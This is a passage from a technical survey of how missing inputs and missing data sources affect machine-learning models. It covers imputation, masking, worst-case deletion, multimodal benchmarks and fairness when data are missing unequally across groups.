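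### Choosing a model on the wrong gaps

A change in the pattern of missing inputs can cause harm even before deployment, when a developer compares several models on validation data and keeps the best. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured this on 64 time-series datasets in *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification*. They trained three classifiers on complete series, then deleted 5% to 30% of the readings from the validation and test series and filled the gaps with straight lines between neighboring readings.

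The deletions were either scattered points or one continuous block. Both were completely random and removed the same number of readings. Linear interpolation usually restores a single lost reading well, but a block can hide an entire peak.

Choosing a classifier on validation data with a different kind of gap from the test data lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) by 1.14 percentage points, and reduced it on 49 of the 64 datasets. The loss was negligible with 5% missing and 2.46 points with 30% missing. Nearly all of it occurred when the validation gaps were blocks and the test gaps were scattered points, because validating on blocks favored classifiers other than the one that was usually best. A developer who knows what pattern the gaps will follow can easily avoid this loss by deleting validation readings in the same pattern.

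### Hiding inputs at random during training

The most common defense is to hide some observed inputs at random during training, usually different ones each time the network processes a case. In the hospital example, hiding 20% of the 500 results gives 600 training patients without a result, 30 of whom are ill. The model then learns to predict 5% for patients without a result, which is exactly right if a fault later deletes 20% of the results. Hiding half the results raises the prediction to 8%, and hiding all of them raises it to 11%. If no fault occurs, hiding more results makes the model worse for the patients whom doctors chose not to test. The developer therefore has to choose how many results to hide by guessing how large the shift will be.

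A model can avoid this compromise if the record distinguishes "not ordered" from "ordered but lost" and the developer uses the second code for the hidden results. The model then learns a risk of 2% for the first group and 20% for the second. Both estimates stay correct however many results the machine loses, as long as doctors order tests as before. MaskTab's separate vectors for natural and artificial gaps work on the same principle, although Zheng and colleagues introduced them for a different purpose.

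Random hiding also prepares a model only for receiving fewer inputs, not more. The model can't learn from it how an input relates to the outcome for patients who never had that input recorded. If a hospital used to reserve a test for its sickest patients and now gives it to everyone, hiding more results during training doesn't help.

*MIRRAMS* (Lee, Kang and Kim, 2025) also uses the hidden inputs to encourage consistent predictions. It trains a transformer with a learned vector for each missing input, using an objective with three terms. The first is the usual classification error on the training case as recorded, and the second is the error on a copy with extra inputs hidden. The third penalizes the network for predicting a different class for the copy than for the original, but only if it is confident about the original. This third term doesn't need the true outcome, so the method can also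 learn from cases without a recorded outcome.

Lee and colleagues report that MIRRAMS beat existing methods on standard tabular datasets under a range of shifts, and even when no values were missing. They don't assume MCAR, MAR or MNAR, and argue that random hiding can produce any pattern that might occur later. But a model can still learn the wrong risk for a pattern it saw in training, as the hospital example shows. Their derivation also assumes that hiding inputs loses little information about the outcome, which is plausible if the inputs carry overlapping information but false if one test result decides the diagnosis.

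The network's structure can also reduce errors when inputs are missing. In *Robustness to Missing Features using Hierarchical Clustering with Split Neural Networks*, Khincha, Sarawgi and colleagues (2020) sorted correlated inputs into groups and gave each group its own part of the network. They trained on the complete rows of a life-expectancy dataset and tested on the incomplete ones. The typical error was 5.1 for an ordinary network, 4.2 with eight groups and 4.0 with two. The grouped networks were also more accurate on complete rows, so better handling of missing inputs may explain only part of the gain.

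### Stopping the network from learning which gaps go together

StableMiss, introduced in *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), reweights the training rows instead of changing their masks by hiding inputs at random. It relies on a theorem similar to Zhou and colleagues' result. If the missingness is MCAR or MAR and the outcome doesn't depend on the mask once all the inputs are known, the best prediction function for each missingness pattern stays the same when the mask distribution shifts.

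StableMiss avoids learning 2^d functions separately by using one network to turn the mask into the weights of a second network, which predicts from the zero-filled inputs. In the running example, the first network should give x1 a weight of 1 when X2 is observed and 1.8 when X2 is missing.

The network may connect this change with the wrong missing input. Suppose a third input, X3, has no bearing on the outcome but is nearly always missing together with X2. A network that raises the weight on x1 whenever X3 is missing will do well in training. If a later fault makes only X3 go missing, the network will predict 1.8 · x1 + x2 even though X2 is present. For x1 = 2 and x2 = 1.6, that gives 5.2, while the right answer is 3.6.

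StableMiss therefore gives extra weight to rows that break the usual associations. Say two inputs are both present in 45% of rows, both missing in 45%, and each is missing alone in 5%. If the rows with only one input missing count nine times as much as the others, whether one input is missing becomes statistically independent of whether the other is. StableMiss also uses weights to remove associations among the input values and, under MAR, between the values and which inputs are missing.

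These weights make the estimate noisier, because 1,000 weighted rows carry about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a penalty for very uneven weights. No weighting can help if X2 and X3 never went missing separately in the training data.

Zhu and colleagues tested StableMiss on house prices with values missing at random (MAR), training it on data with about half of the values missing. On test data with 10% missing, its typical error was 70% higher than that of StableMiss trained on data with 10% missing. NeuMiss's error was 124% above that benchmark. StableMiss was also slightly less accurate with 10% of values missing than with 50% missing, although it had far more information about each house.

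Another test used traffic speeds from Chengdu, China, where the gaps in the data were natural. The average missing rate fell from 37% in the first half of 2018 to 23% in the second, possibly because the city had installed more and better sensors. StableMiss predicted speeds with a typical error of 11.8 km/h, compared with 14.0 for the next best method and 15.1 for NeuMiss.

When the pattern of missing inputs stayed the same, NeuMiss was sometimes up to 2% better than StableMiss on simulated, normally distributed data, so StableMiss loses little accuracy there. The main limitation of StableMiss is that its theorem relies on an assumption that fails when doctors skip tests for reasons that aren't in the record. A missing result then predicts the outcome in a way that can change, and the theorem doesn't apply.

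### Models that avoid incomplete inputs

A model can't be misled by a gap in an input that it doesn't use. Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values*, train models to minimize

expected prediction error + α · ρ,

where ρ is the share of cases in which the model needs at least one missing value to make its prediction. They call ρ the missingness reliance. A larger α makes the model avoid gaps more strongly.

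Decision trees suit this approach because they use only some of their inputs for each case. In one of Stempfle and colleagues' examples, an ordinary tree for diagnosing cognitive impairment starts with the result of a brain scan, which is missing for 77% of patients. The alternative tree starts with a short memory test and uses the scan only if the score is low, and all patients with low scores have had a scan. Its AUROC is 0.73, against 0.74 for the ordinary tree, and its reliance on missing values is zero.

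A linear model uses the same inputs for everyone, so it can only drop an input for everyone. Stempfle and colleagues give each weight a penalty of λ + αm, where m is the fraction of cases in which the input is missing. If λ is 0.01 and α is 0.1, an input that is missing half the time has a penalty of 0.06, six times that of an input that is never missing.

The table shows AUROC on three of their datasets, with reliance in brackets. The avoiding models are those with the lowest reliance among the models that reached at least 95% of the best validation AUROC.

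| Model | Suspected dementia | Credit risk | High blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.750 (66%) | 0.773 (65%) | 0.816 (100%) |
| Avoiding random forest | 0.780 (3%) | 0.763 (6%) | 0.840 (0.2%) |
| XGBoost | 0.790 (61%) | 0.784 (69%) | 0.848 (96%) |
| Avoiding boosted trees | 0.785 (2%) | 0.756 (6%) | 0.832 (0.3%) |
| NeuMiss | 0.764 (67%) | 0.790 (75%) | 0.855 (100%) |

Avoiding missing inputs lowered AUROC by at most 0.028 compared with XGBoost, and the random forest that avoided them beat the ordinary random forest on two of the three datasets. The blood-pressure data suited this approach especially well because the survey had used different equipment in different years to measure the same thing, so the model could often use another measurement in place of a missing one.

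These reductions in reliance depend on overlap or order in the gaps. If each input goes missing completely at random, reliance can't fall below the missing rate of an input that the model always uses. The method also doesn't use the gaps themselves to predict the outcome, so Stempfle and colleagues expect it to do worse than missing indicators when gaps are informative.

Stempfle and colleagues warn that a shift can hurt these models as well. The tree for cognitive impairment depends on the rule that patients with low memory scores get a scan. If the scanner breaks down, the tree needs a value that was never missing at that point in training. Additional missing values are harmless only in inputs the model has learned to leave out. The models they built are linear and tree-based. A standard neural network would be harder to adapt because its first layer uses every input for every case.

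### Preparing for the most harmful deletion

If a developer has no idea which inputs will disappear, one option is to prepare for the worst. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, describe training as a game in which one player chooses the weights w of a linear classifier and an opponent then deletes the k inputs of each case whose loss does the most damage. With classes y_i coded as +1 and −1, the objective is

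min over w of ½ · ‖w‖² + C · Σ_i max over deletions of k inputs of [1 − y_i · (w · x_i after deletion)]₊.

The brackets with a plus sign mean that negative values count as zero. A case therefore adds no penalty if the classifier still puts it on the right side by a margin of at least 1 after the deletion. The first term discourages large weights, and C sets the balance between that term and the penalties.

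Suppose four inputs contribute 3, 0.5, 0 and 0 to the margin of one case, for a total of 3.5. If k is 1, the opponent deletes the first input, the margin falls to 0.5 and the penalty is 0.5. If the contributions are instead 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, the total is the same, but a margin of 2.5 remains after the deletion and there is no penalty. The objective therefore favors classifiers that don't depend on only a few inputs.

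For a linear classifier, the k inputs whose deletion does the most harm are easy to find, because they are the ones that contribute most to the correct prediction. Globerson and Roweis use this to turn training against worst-case deletions into a standard optimization problem that can be solved exactly. In a neural network, the effect of deleting one input depends on which others are present, so the worst combination is much harder to find.

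One test used simulated data with 20 inputs, one of which was far more informative than the rest. As that input was deleted from more of the test cases, the error of an ordinary linear classifier (a support vector machine) rose, while the error of the worst-case classifier stayed roughly constant. On handwritten digits, the opponent removed the 50 pixels whose deletion made a five look most like a three.

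Worst-case training prepares a model for deletions more harmful than most real faults, which can reduce its accuracy. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) compared it with training that minimizes the average error under random deletion. On handwritten digits, the average-case method with a logistic loss made fewer errors at every deletion rate. *Dropout Training for Support Vector Machines* (2014) also found that training with random deletion outperformed both ordinary and worst-case training once more than 10% of the pixels were missing.

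Both comparisons deleted test pixels at random, the condition the average-case methods were trained for. They show that worst-case training is too pessimistic for random faults, but neither tested it against an opponent who chooses which inputs to delete, such as a spammer who removes the words that would identify a message as spam.

### When people choose what to hide

People who know that a model will judge them can also cause a missingness shift by deliberately withholding inputs. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants partly on an optional test with results spread evenly from 0 to 100, and it fills blanks with the average, 50. Everyone with a result below 50 does better by leaving it out, so the average among the blanks becomes 25. If the bank retrains its model and treats a blank as 25, applicants between 25 and 50 will report their results again. Only those below 25 will still withhold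 theirs, and the average among the blanks will fall to 12.5. Each new model changes who withholds, so the data it was trained on no longer match the applicants it scores.

The bank can end this cycle by ensuring that reporting a value never lowers an applicant's score. Logistic regression has this property if no input or weight is negative and blanks count as zero. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) used credit data from four countries to test several classifiers that remove the incentive to withhold values. Their accuracy was the same whether applicants reported everything or hid whatever hurt them.

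However, the restriction can greatly reduce accuracy. The modified logistic regression had an accuracy of 0.862 on the Australian data but only 0.499 on the Taiwanese data. Dividing the inputs into a few ranges raised the accuracy on the Taiwanese data to 0.695. One likely reason for the basic version's low accuracy is that it can only count a higher value in an applicant's favor, which is wrong for an input such as overdue debt. Treating a blank as the worst possible value also gives the lowest score to an honest applicant who never took the test.

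## When a whole sensor or data source is lost

A modality is one kind of input, such as the image, the text or the audio track of a video. Many networks combine several modalities, and any of them can disappear entirely when a camera fails, a patient refuses a scan or an electrode comes off. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Buffer Replay Enhances the Robustness of Multimodal Learning Under Missing-Modality*, credit the first benchmark of this problem to a 2022 paper by Mengmeng Ma and colleagues, *Are Multimodal Transformers Robust to Missing Modality?*

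Losing a whole source, unlike losing scattered values, may leave little from which to reconstruct what is missing. A lost heart-rate reading is usually close to the readings before and after it, but if nobody attached the monitor, only other sources remain, and they may contain little information about heart rate. A network trained on several sources together may also have learned to depend on one of them. If that source is missing, a transformer can leave it out of attention, but this doesn't change the weights that were trained to work with it.

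### Two ways to measure the loss

Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, study networks that take text and an image, and define two gaps for the case in which the image is missing:

missing-modality gap = score of the joint model with both inputs − its score with text alone

unimodal robustness gap = score of a model trained on text alone − score of the joint model with text alone

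In the running example, let X1 be the text, X2 the image and Y = X1 + X2. The joint model has no error with both inputs and a mean squared error of 1.0 when zero replaces X2. A model trained on X1 alone has an error of 0.36. The first gap, between the joint model with and without X2, is therefore 1.0. The second gap, between the joint model without X2 and the model trained on X1 alone, is 0.64. The remaining 0.36 comes from losing information that only X2 contained.

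Sui and colleagues trained 27 combinations of network and dataset, then replaced every test image with a blank input. The networks included fusion networks, which process text and image separately and merge the results; two-tower networks, which map both into a shared space; and vision-language models (here BLIP-2), which connect an image encoder to a language model. The tasks were detecting hateful memes, judging whether a sentence fits a picture, and classifying chest X-rays paired with their reports. The scores are F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and runs from 0 to 100.

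Removing the image lowered the joint model's score by an average of 4.7 points (the missing-modality gap), with drops ranging from 0.1 to 20.3. Without the image, the joint model also did worse than the text-only model in all 27 combinations, by an average of 3.3 points (the unimodal gap, calculated from the same scores). The text-only model doesn't have the image either, so lost information explains only the other 1.4 points, less than a third of the average drop.

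The largest gap occurred on the picture-and-sentence task, in a fusion network with cross-attention, which lets the text and image features influence each other. The network scored 86.6 with both inputs and 66.4 without the image, while the text-only model scored 81.9. The text-only score is suspiciously high for a question about a picture, and the dataset's sentences are known to contain wording clues. But the same ordering appeared on A-OKVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, with accuracies of 50.8% for the joint model with both inputs, 47.2% for the text-only model and 38.9% for the joint model without the image. The ordering also held when text was removed instead of images.

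Dependence on the image may not be the only cause, because the text-only model was trained with the blank image, while the joint model first received it during testing.

### A rotation inside the network

Sui and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. A layer responds strongly to some directions of its input and weakly to others. Suppose a text-only layer responds only to the first of two input numbers. Rotating its preferred direction by 16° makes the response 0.96 times the first number plus 0.28 times the second. If the second number depends on the image, a blank image now changes the response.

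They found the strongest input directions in each layer of the joint model and measured their angles to the corresponding directions in its text-only twin. The average angle in the layers that combine text and image had a correlation of 0.91 with the missing-modality gap across the 27 combinations, after adjusting for differences between model families. In the cross-attention network with the 20-point gap, the angle was about 16° in one of the cross-attention layers and 2° in the final classifier.

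To test the idea, they took eight directions in one layer and rotated them three quarters of the way back toward the text-only model. This raised the cross-attention network's score without the image from 66.4 to 74.4, closing about half of the gap to the text-only model, and lowered its score with both inputs by only 0.1. The same edit did not improve BLIP-2's score.

One control is hard to reconcile with the geometric account. It rotated the same directions toward the same target along a slightly different path and scored only 66.8. By Sui and colleagues' formulas, the two paths end at most about 4° apart for any direction, and much less than 1° apart for a starting angle of 16°. Such a small difference seems unlikely to explain a gap of almost 8 points.

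### Lost channels and gaps within a channel

*MuteBench* (Zheng, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compares losing whole input channels with losing blocks of time within them. Its nine datasets contain over 390,000 samples of physiological data, including heart signals, sleep recordings, wearable-sensor data and intensive-care records. The researchers either removed each channel with a probability of 20% or 50%, or deleted blocks of time covering 20% or 50% of every channel.

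Losing whole channels reduced AUROC more than losing blocks did on seven of the nine datasets. The difference was large for MIMIC-IV, an intensive-care dataset whose four input streams include images, text and heart recordings. At the 50% rate, AUROC fell by an average of 0.041 to 0.072, depending on the type of network, when whole streams were missing, and by 0.011 to 0.014 when blocks were missing. On Chapman-Shaoxing, where twelve electrocardiogram (ECG) leads record the same heartbeats from different angles, missing blocks did more harm than missing leads. Losing a source therefore matters less when the remaining sources contain much of the same information.

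The benchmark covers six networks of three types. Channel-independent networks process each channel separately before combining them. The shared-specific network, ShaSpec, separates features the sources share from those specific to each source, so the shared features can partly replace a lost source. Mixture-of-experts networks send each input to a few of many specialized subnetworks. The table shows the drop in AUROC at the 50% rate, averaged over the nine datasets.

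| Fusion design | Whole channels missing | Blocks missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared-specific (1 network) | 0.019 | 0.015 |
| Channel-independent (2 networks) | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| Mixture-of-experts (3 networks) | 0.068 | 0.036 |

This ranking changed when Zheng and colleagues retrained one network of each type at a similar size on two datasets. With half of the channels missing, ShaSpec had the highest AUROC on both, but the mixture-of-experts network had the smallest average drop, about half of ShaSpec's. A network with a smaller drop doesn't always predict better. In the full benchmark with half of the channels missing, a mixture-of-experts network had the highest AUROC on five of the nine datasets because it had started from a higher score. ShaSpec's average drop in the table is also smaller because it includes a dataset of hospital stays on which ShaSpec scored only 0.610 with complete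 data, so its score had little room to fall.

In the main tests, the training data had the same kind and rate of gaps as the test data, so the results are for networks already trained to handle such gaps. In a smaller experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained networks on one ECG dataset, adapted only the final layer to another, and removed leads only during testing. AUROC fell by 0.013 for ShaSpec, 0.033 for a channel-independent network and 0.071 for a mixture-of-experts network.

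### When text does most of the work

In *MissMAC-Bench*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026) object to training and testing models with the same pattern of gaps, because developers rarely know in advance what will go missing. They compare 27 methods for recognizing sentiment and emotion from speech transcripts, audio and video. Each method must use one model for every combination of inputs and, with two exceptions, can't learn the pattern of gaps used in testing during training.

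Predictions were more accurate from text alone than from audio and video together. On CMU-MOSI, a set of 2,199 clips from film reviews, the best method had an F1 of 86.0 for telling positive from negative opinions with text alone, but only 58.0 with audio and video. With a larger language model, the best score was 89.6 from text and 52.1 from audio and video, although that comparison included fewer methods. On the larger CMU-MOSEI dataset, the scores with the smaller model were 85.5 from text and 73.8 from audio and video.

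Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger language models make networks rely more on text and learn less from the other sources. The scores are consistent with this, but another explanation may be that audio and video contain less information about sentiment. Comparing each method with a model trained on audio and video alone would help separate the two explanations, as Sui and colleagues' second gap does for text and images.

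### Dropping a source during training

Modality dropout extends the random hiding of single inputs to whole sources. In some training cases, the developer replaces the entire image with a blank, so the network has to learn to predict without it. Sui and colleagues tested a systematic version that uses every case both ways:

total loss = loss with both inputs + 0.5 · loss with the image blank.

Dropping the image at random from a third of the training cases would give the same balance on average. The table compares this method with two ways of changing one layer of a trained model: training a small correction on cases without images, and applying the rotation described above. Each cell gives the F1 score on the picture-and-sentence task, first without the image and then with both inputs.

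| Method | Cross-attention fusion | Two-tower network | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model, unchanged | 66.4 / 86.6 | 74.2 / 76.6 | 70.6 / 81.7 |
| Correction to one layer | 72.4 / 85.0 | 75.2 / 73.0 | 70.9 / 81.0 |
| Rotation of one layer | 74.4 / 86.5 | 75.6 / 75.7 | 70.7 / 81.7 |
| Training with and without the image | 79.9 / 85.7 | 76.3 / 75.2 | 75.1 / 81.2 |
| Separate text-only model | 81.9 / – | 76.5 / – | 77.5 / – |

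Training both ways closed 64% to 91% of the gap to the text-only model but lost 0.5 to 1.4 points when nothing was missing. The rotation lost at most 1.0 point but closed less of the gap.

None of these methods beat the separate text-only model. A developer who can detect that the image is missing could therefore switch to that model and keep using the unchanged joint model for complete cases. This is the idea of pattern submodels, and it is more practical for whole sources than for single inputs because there are fewer combinations. Two sources need three models and three sources need seven, but twelve ECG leads would need 4,095.

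Dropout doesn't guarantee robustness. Maestro, one of the mixture-of-experts networks in MuteBench, gradually raises its dropout rate to 40% during training. On data from nine wearable-sensor channels, its AUROC fell from 0.956 to 0.864 when half the channels were missing, while ShaSpec's fell from 0.959 to 0.936. Lin and colleagues also warn that such methods often reduce accuracy on complete inputs.

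### Learned placeholders and prompts

A network can use learned vectors for a missing source instead of a fixed blank. Prompt methods add such vectors to a large pretrained network and train them while leaving most of the network's weights unchanged. An early method, MAP, learns separate prompts for different combinations of missing sources. Its successor, DCP, also makes the prompts depend on the input.

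Zhu and colleagues argue that details from the early layers fade as the signal passes through a deep network, which matters more when one source is absent. Their method, Replay Prompting, works as follows:

1. Replace missing text with an empty string, or a missing image with a uniform one.
2. Add learned vectors for each source and a set that all sources share.
3. Update these vectors with features from each layer, and add them back to the input of the next layer.

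In the Food-101 task, a model names a dish from a photograph and text. Every method was trained on complete pairs, then tested with the text removed from 30% of cases. Accuracy was 82.9% for the original two-tower network, 83.9% for MAP, 85.2% for DCP and 86.1% for Replay Prompting. When the text was removed from every test case, Replay Prompting reached 72.1%. With nothing missing, all the methods scored close to the original network's 90.1%, so the prompts reduced accuracy by almost nothing. Replay Prompting added only 0.2% more parameters to train.

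Other methods of this kind did worse when Sui and colleagues, who were promoting a competing method, removed the image from every test case. Flex-MoE, which keeps a bank of learned placeholders, raised the cross-attention network's score on the picture-and-sentence task from 66.4 to 70.7 but lowered it by 9 to 10 points on the other two tasks. MoRA, which adds small trainable corrections to both encoders of a two-tower network, lowered the score in all six comparisons with the image missing, and by 1.9 to 4.5 points with both inputs present.

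### Rebuilding the missing features

A network can also estimate the features of the missing source from those of the others. Features are easier to predict than a full image because they omit most of its detail. In Sui and colleagues' tests, SMIL, which does this, raised the cross-attention network's score on the picture-and-sentence task from 66.4 to 72.2. It lowered the scores on memes and X-rays by about 1 point, possibly because the text in those tasks gives little information about the picture.

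Methods that generate missing information were among the best on average in MissMAC-Bench's random-removal tests. Lin and colleagues note that these methods mostly preserve accuracy on complete inputs, because the original network can stay unchanged. The main drawback of these methods is the extra computation.

MuteBench used a diffusion model to reconstruct missing parts of ECG signals from the PTB-XL dataset. Filling in missing blocks of time raised average AUROC by 0.001 to 0.038, but filling in whole missing leads lowered it by 0.006 to 0.028. The model processed each lead separately, so it had no data from which to rebuild a missing one. ECG leads overlap heavily (lead III is by definition lead II minus lead I), so a model that used the other leads could do much better. The experiment shows that a tool for repairing short gaps can't replace a lost source, but not whether a model could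 reconstruct that source from others.

### Adapting while in use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network to the unlabeled cases it receives in use. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation under Reliability and Availability Modality Shifts*, combine it with feature reconstruction for networks that take video and audio. For each batch of new cases, their method does the following:

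1. The network predicts the classes as usual.
2. The method uses these predictions to update the means and covariances of each class's features, for video, audio and the two combined.
3. If a case has no audio, it estimates the combined features from the video features, using the conditional-mean formula for normal data. It does this once for each possible class and weights the results by how likely each class is.
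4. It adds a small share of the resulting class scores to the network's own scores, and adjusts the layers that combine the sources so that the two agree better.

In 50% to 90% of the test cases, they removed audio, video or a mixture of the two. Average accuracy rose from 64.9% to 66.2% on Kinetics50 (50 kinds of human action) and from 47.6% to 48.1% on VGGSound (309 classes of events).

These gains are small, and adaptation can easily reduce accuracy. On VGGSound, all nine competing methods had lower average accuracy than the unadapted network. With audio missing from 90% of cases, one of them, READ, cut accuracy from 32.8% to 18.0%. Without labels, an adapting network has to learn partly from its own predictions, so it can reinforce its mistakes.

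Even Li and colleagues' method did slightly worse than no adaptation (46.3% against 46.7%) when half of the VGGSound cases had no audio. A developer who expects a source to be missing only occasionally would therefore need to check that adaptation doesn't worsen predictions for the complete cases.

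## Who bears the errors: fairness when data are missing unequally

A model's average error can hide large differences between groups. In the running example, suppose there are two equally large groups, A and B, with the same distribution of inputs and outcomes. X2 is missing by chance for 10% of group A and 40% of group B. The lowest possible squared error is 0 for complete cases and 0.36 when X2 is missing, so even the Bayes predictor has a mean squared error of 0.036 in group A and 0.144 in group B. A complete-data model with zero filling has a squared error of 1.0 when X2 is missing, so its mean squared error is 0.10 in group A and 0.40 in group B.

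Group B's error of 0.40 therefore has two parts. Missing information accounts for 0.144, and only measuring X2 for more people can reduce that part. The other 0.256 comes from the method, and a better method can remove it.

| Predictor | Error in group A | Error in group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes predictor | 0.036 | 0.144 | 0.108 |
| Complete-data model, zero filling | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
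| Linear model retrained on zero-filled data | 0.101 | 0.245 | 0.144 |
| The same, with group B only a tenth of the training data | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.198 |

Retraining the linear model greatly helps group B and slightly hurts group A, because the retrained weights are a compromise between complete and incomplete cases. If group B is a small minority, the compromise suits group A better.

A smaller difference in error between groups isn't always an improvement. If the developer deleted X2 for a third of the people in group A who have it, 40% of each group would lack it. The Bayes predictor's error would then be 0.144 in both groups, but nobody in group B would get a better prediction.

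### How to measure a gap between groups

Most research on this subject concerns yes-or-no decisions. Suppose a bank receives 200 loan applications from each of two groups. In the first group, 100 applicants would repay, and the bank approves 80 of them and 10 of the others. In the second, 60 would repay, and the bank approves 42 of them and 14 of the others.

| Measure | First group | Second group | Gap |
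|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (approvals among those who would repay) | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| False positive rate (approvals among those who wouldn't) | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Selection rate (approvals among all applicants) | 45% | 28% | 17 points |

The false negative rate is 100% minus the true positive rate, so it has the same 10-point gap. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, while statistical parity requires equal selection rates. These two standards can conflict. A bank that could foresee every repayment would approve 50% of the first group and 30% of the second, which would satisfy equalized odds but widen the selection gap to 20 points.

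### Why some groups have more missing values

The High School Longitudinal Study (HSLS) is a US survey of more than 23,000 students. *Fairness without Imputation* (Jeong, Wang and Calmon, 2022) reports 6–7% more missing values in the parent survey for Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander students than for White and Asian students. On questions about a second caregiver, the difference was 15%, because more of these students live with a single parent. Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues examined five research datasets and also found that higher rates of missing values were associated with membership in historically disadvantaged groups.

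In medicine, Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, describe three ways in which such differences arise:

- **Access.** Some patients live far from a hospital or lack insurance, so they have fewer tests. Within each group, values may still be missing completely at random.
- **Guidelines.** Testing rules may fit the group that researchers studied most. Men with heart failure more often report chest pain and women more often report fatigue, so a rule based on chest pain leaves more women untested. If the record includes the symptoms, the data are MAR.
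- **Expectations.** Doctors may order a test only when they expect an abnormal result, which makes the data MNAR.

The same paper examined 36,296 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III, a widely used hospital database. On their first day, Black, female and publicly insured patients had fewer test orders on average (5.2 to 5.7, against 5.9 to 6.1 in the comparison groups). They had about the same number of different tests, so the main difference was that their results were less up to date. The records can't show whether medical need explains the difference in orders.

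### Filling in values can favor one group

Jeong and colleagues derived how unequal mean filling can be. In their setting, each group's values are missing completely at random, no other inputs are available, and the developer fills in the constant with the lowest squared error over all missing values. The gap between the groups' imputation errors is then

|(p_B − p_A) · (m_B − m_A)² + v_A − v_B|,

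where p is each group's share of all the missing values, m is its mean and v is its variance.

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and a feature is missing for 10% of A and 40% of B, so B has 80% of the missing values. If the feature's mean is 0 in A and 1 in B, and its variance is the same in both, the single fill-in value that minimizes squared error is 0.8. It adds 0.64 to the mean squared error on A's missing values and 0.04 on B's, so the group with fewer missing values is worse off. In practice, developers usually fill in the mean of the recorded values, which is 0.4 here. That adds 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B, so B is worse off instead.

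The formula measures the error per missing value, so it ignores how many values each group is missing. In the running example, the two groups have the same mean and variance, and the formula gives a gap of zero even though Group B's predictions are four times as bad as Group A's.

Jeong and colleagues suggest replacing missing values with each group's own mean when the group means differ a lot and law and ethics allow it. Jeanselme and colleagues prove that this can make the filled-in values less accurate for the group it is meant to help. For example, suppose doctors in one group weigh only patients who look overweight. The recorded weights in that group average 90 kg, the recorded weights of all patients average 80 kg, and the group's missing weights average 75 kg. The group's own mean is then 15 kg too high, while the overall mean is only 5 kg too high. A developer can't check this because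 the records don't include the missing weights.

They also simulated 100,000 patients in a majority and 1,000 in a minority whose illness affected the inputs differently. They deleted values in three ways, one for each cause listed above, and trained logistic regressions after five kinds of imputation. The AUROC over all patients hardly depended on the imputation method. In the minority, when the cause was access, the AUROC differed by more than 0.1 between imputing overall means and imputing group means. The method with the smallest gap between the groups was different for each cause: group means for access, MICE for guidelines, and MICE with group membership and missing indicators for expectations.

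In an experiment on MIMIC-III, a model predicted survival over the following week, and the hospital was assumed to be able to give priority care to 30% of patients. Filling in missing values with overall means gave almost the same AUROC (0.745) as using separate means for Black and other patients (0.744). With separate means, the model overlooked a larger share of high-risk Black patients than of other high-risk patients, and with overall means it overlooked a smaller share. Chance may explain part of this reversal, because the test set had only about 3,600 patients and probably few of them were both Black and at high risk. Still, a developer who compares only the overall scores could miss a difference between the groups.

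### No fill suits every later model

Jeong and colleagues also prove that no imputation method guarantees an accurate and fair result for every type of model trained afterward. Suppose everyone in group A has a recorded value of 0 and the outcome "no", while everyone in group B has a missing value and the outcome "yes". A model that can only predict "yes" above some cutoff is perfect if the missing values are filled with a number above 0, but a model that can only predict "yes" below some cutoff needs a number below 0. Any fill that works for one model fails for the other, which will then either have a large gap in accuracy between the groups or be wrong for everyone.

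The theorem depends on restricting the models in this way. A flexible network could learn either rule, so an unusual fill on either side of 0 would work. This fits Le Morvan and colleagues' result that almost any smooth fill is good enough for a sufficiently flexible predictor. The practical risk is greatest with simple models, which are common where decisions must be explained.

Imputation shift, the mismatch described earlier between the values filled in during training and those filled in during use, can also harm one group more than another. It arises, for example, when a developer withholds the training means for privacy reasons and a hospital has to estimate its own. Jeong and colleagues bound how much this mismatch can widen the gap between groups. Each group's contribution to the bound is proportional to its missing rate, so in the running example the same mismatch contributes four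 times as much for group B as for group A.

Their alternative to imputation is a set of decision trees called Fair MIP Forest. At each branch, a tree sends all cases with a missing value either left or right, whichever is better for the objective

classification error + λ · gap between the groups.

A larger λ puts more weight on fairness. Optimizing each tree is slow, so the search stops after 60 seconds per tree, and the forest combines the votes of about 30 trees. The experiments compared the forest with three existing fairness methods, each combined with mean or nearest-neighbor imputation, on three datasets.

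On COMPAS, a dataset about whether criminal defendants reoffend, the forest was more accurate than the other methods at the same gap in false negative rates. On Adult, a census dataset about incomes, it tied with the best of them. On HSLS, it was the most accurate when the developer tolerated a larger gap, but another method achieved a smaller gap, of about 0.01. The missing values in COMPAS and Adult were artificial, with rates chosen to make an ordinary tree unfair, so only HSLS tests the forest on data with naturally missing values.

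### What a fairness correction can't recover

Many fairness methods take complete data and search for the most accurate model whose gap stays below a limit. To use them, developers usually impute first. Feng, Calmon and Wang (2023), in *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values*, prove that this order can be costly when the mask carries information about the outcome. For any limit on the gap and any number a below 1/3, there is a dataset for which

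best accuracy after imputation ≤ best accuracy with the mask − a.

In that dataset, the mask carries h(a) bits of information about the outcome, where h is the function from the earlier bound for graphs. This is 0.47 bits for a loss of 10 percentage points and 0.88 bits for a loss of 30 points.

For example, suppose 45% of people answer "yes" to a question, 45% answer "no" and 10% leave it blank. Everyone who leaves it blank has the outcome, and nobody else does. A model given the mask makes no errors in any group. If the developer instead fills the blanks with "yes" or "no", the most accurate model predicts that nobody has the outcome, which is right for 90% of people. More data or a different fairness method can't recover the lost 10 percentage points of accuracy.

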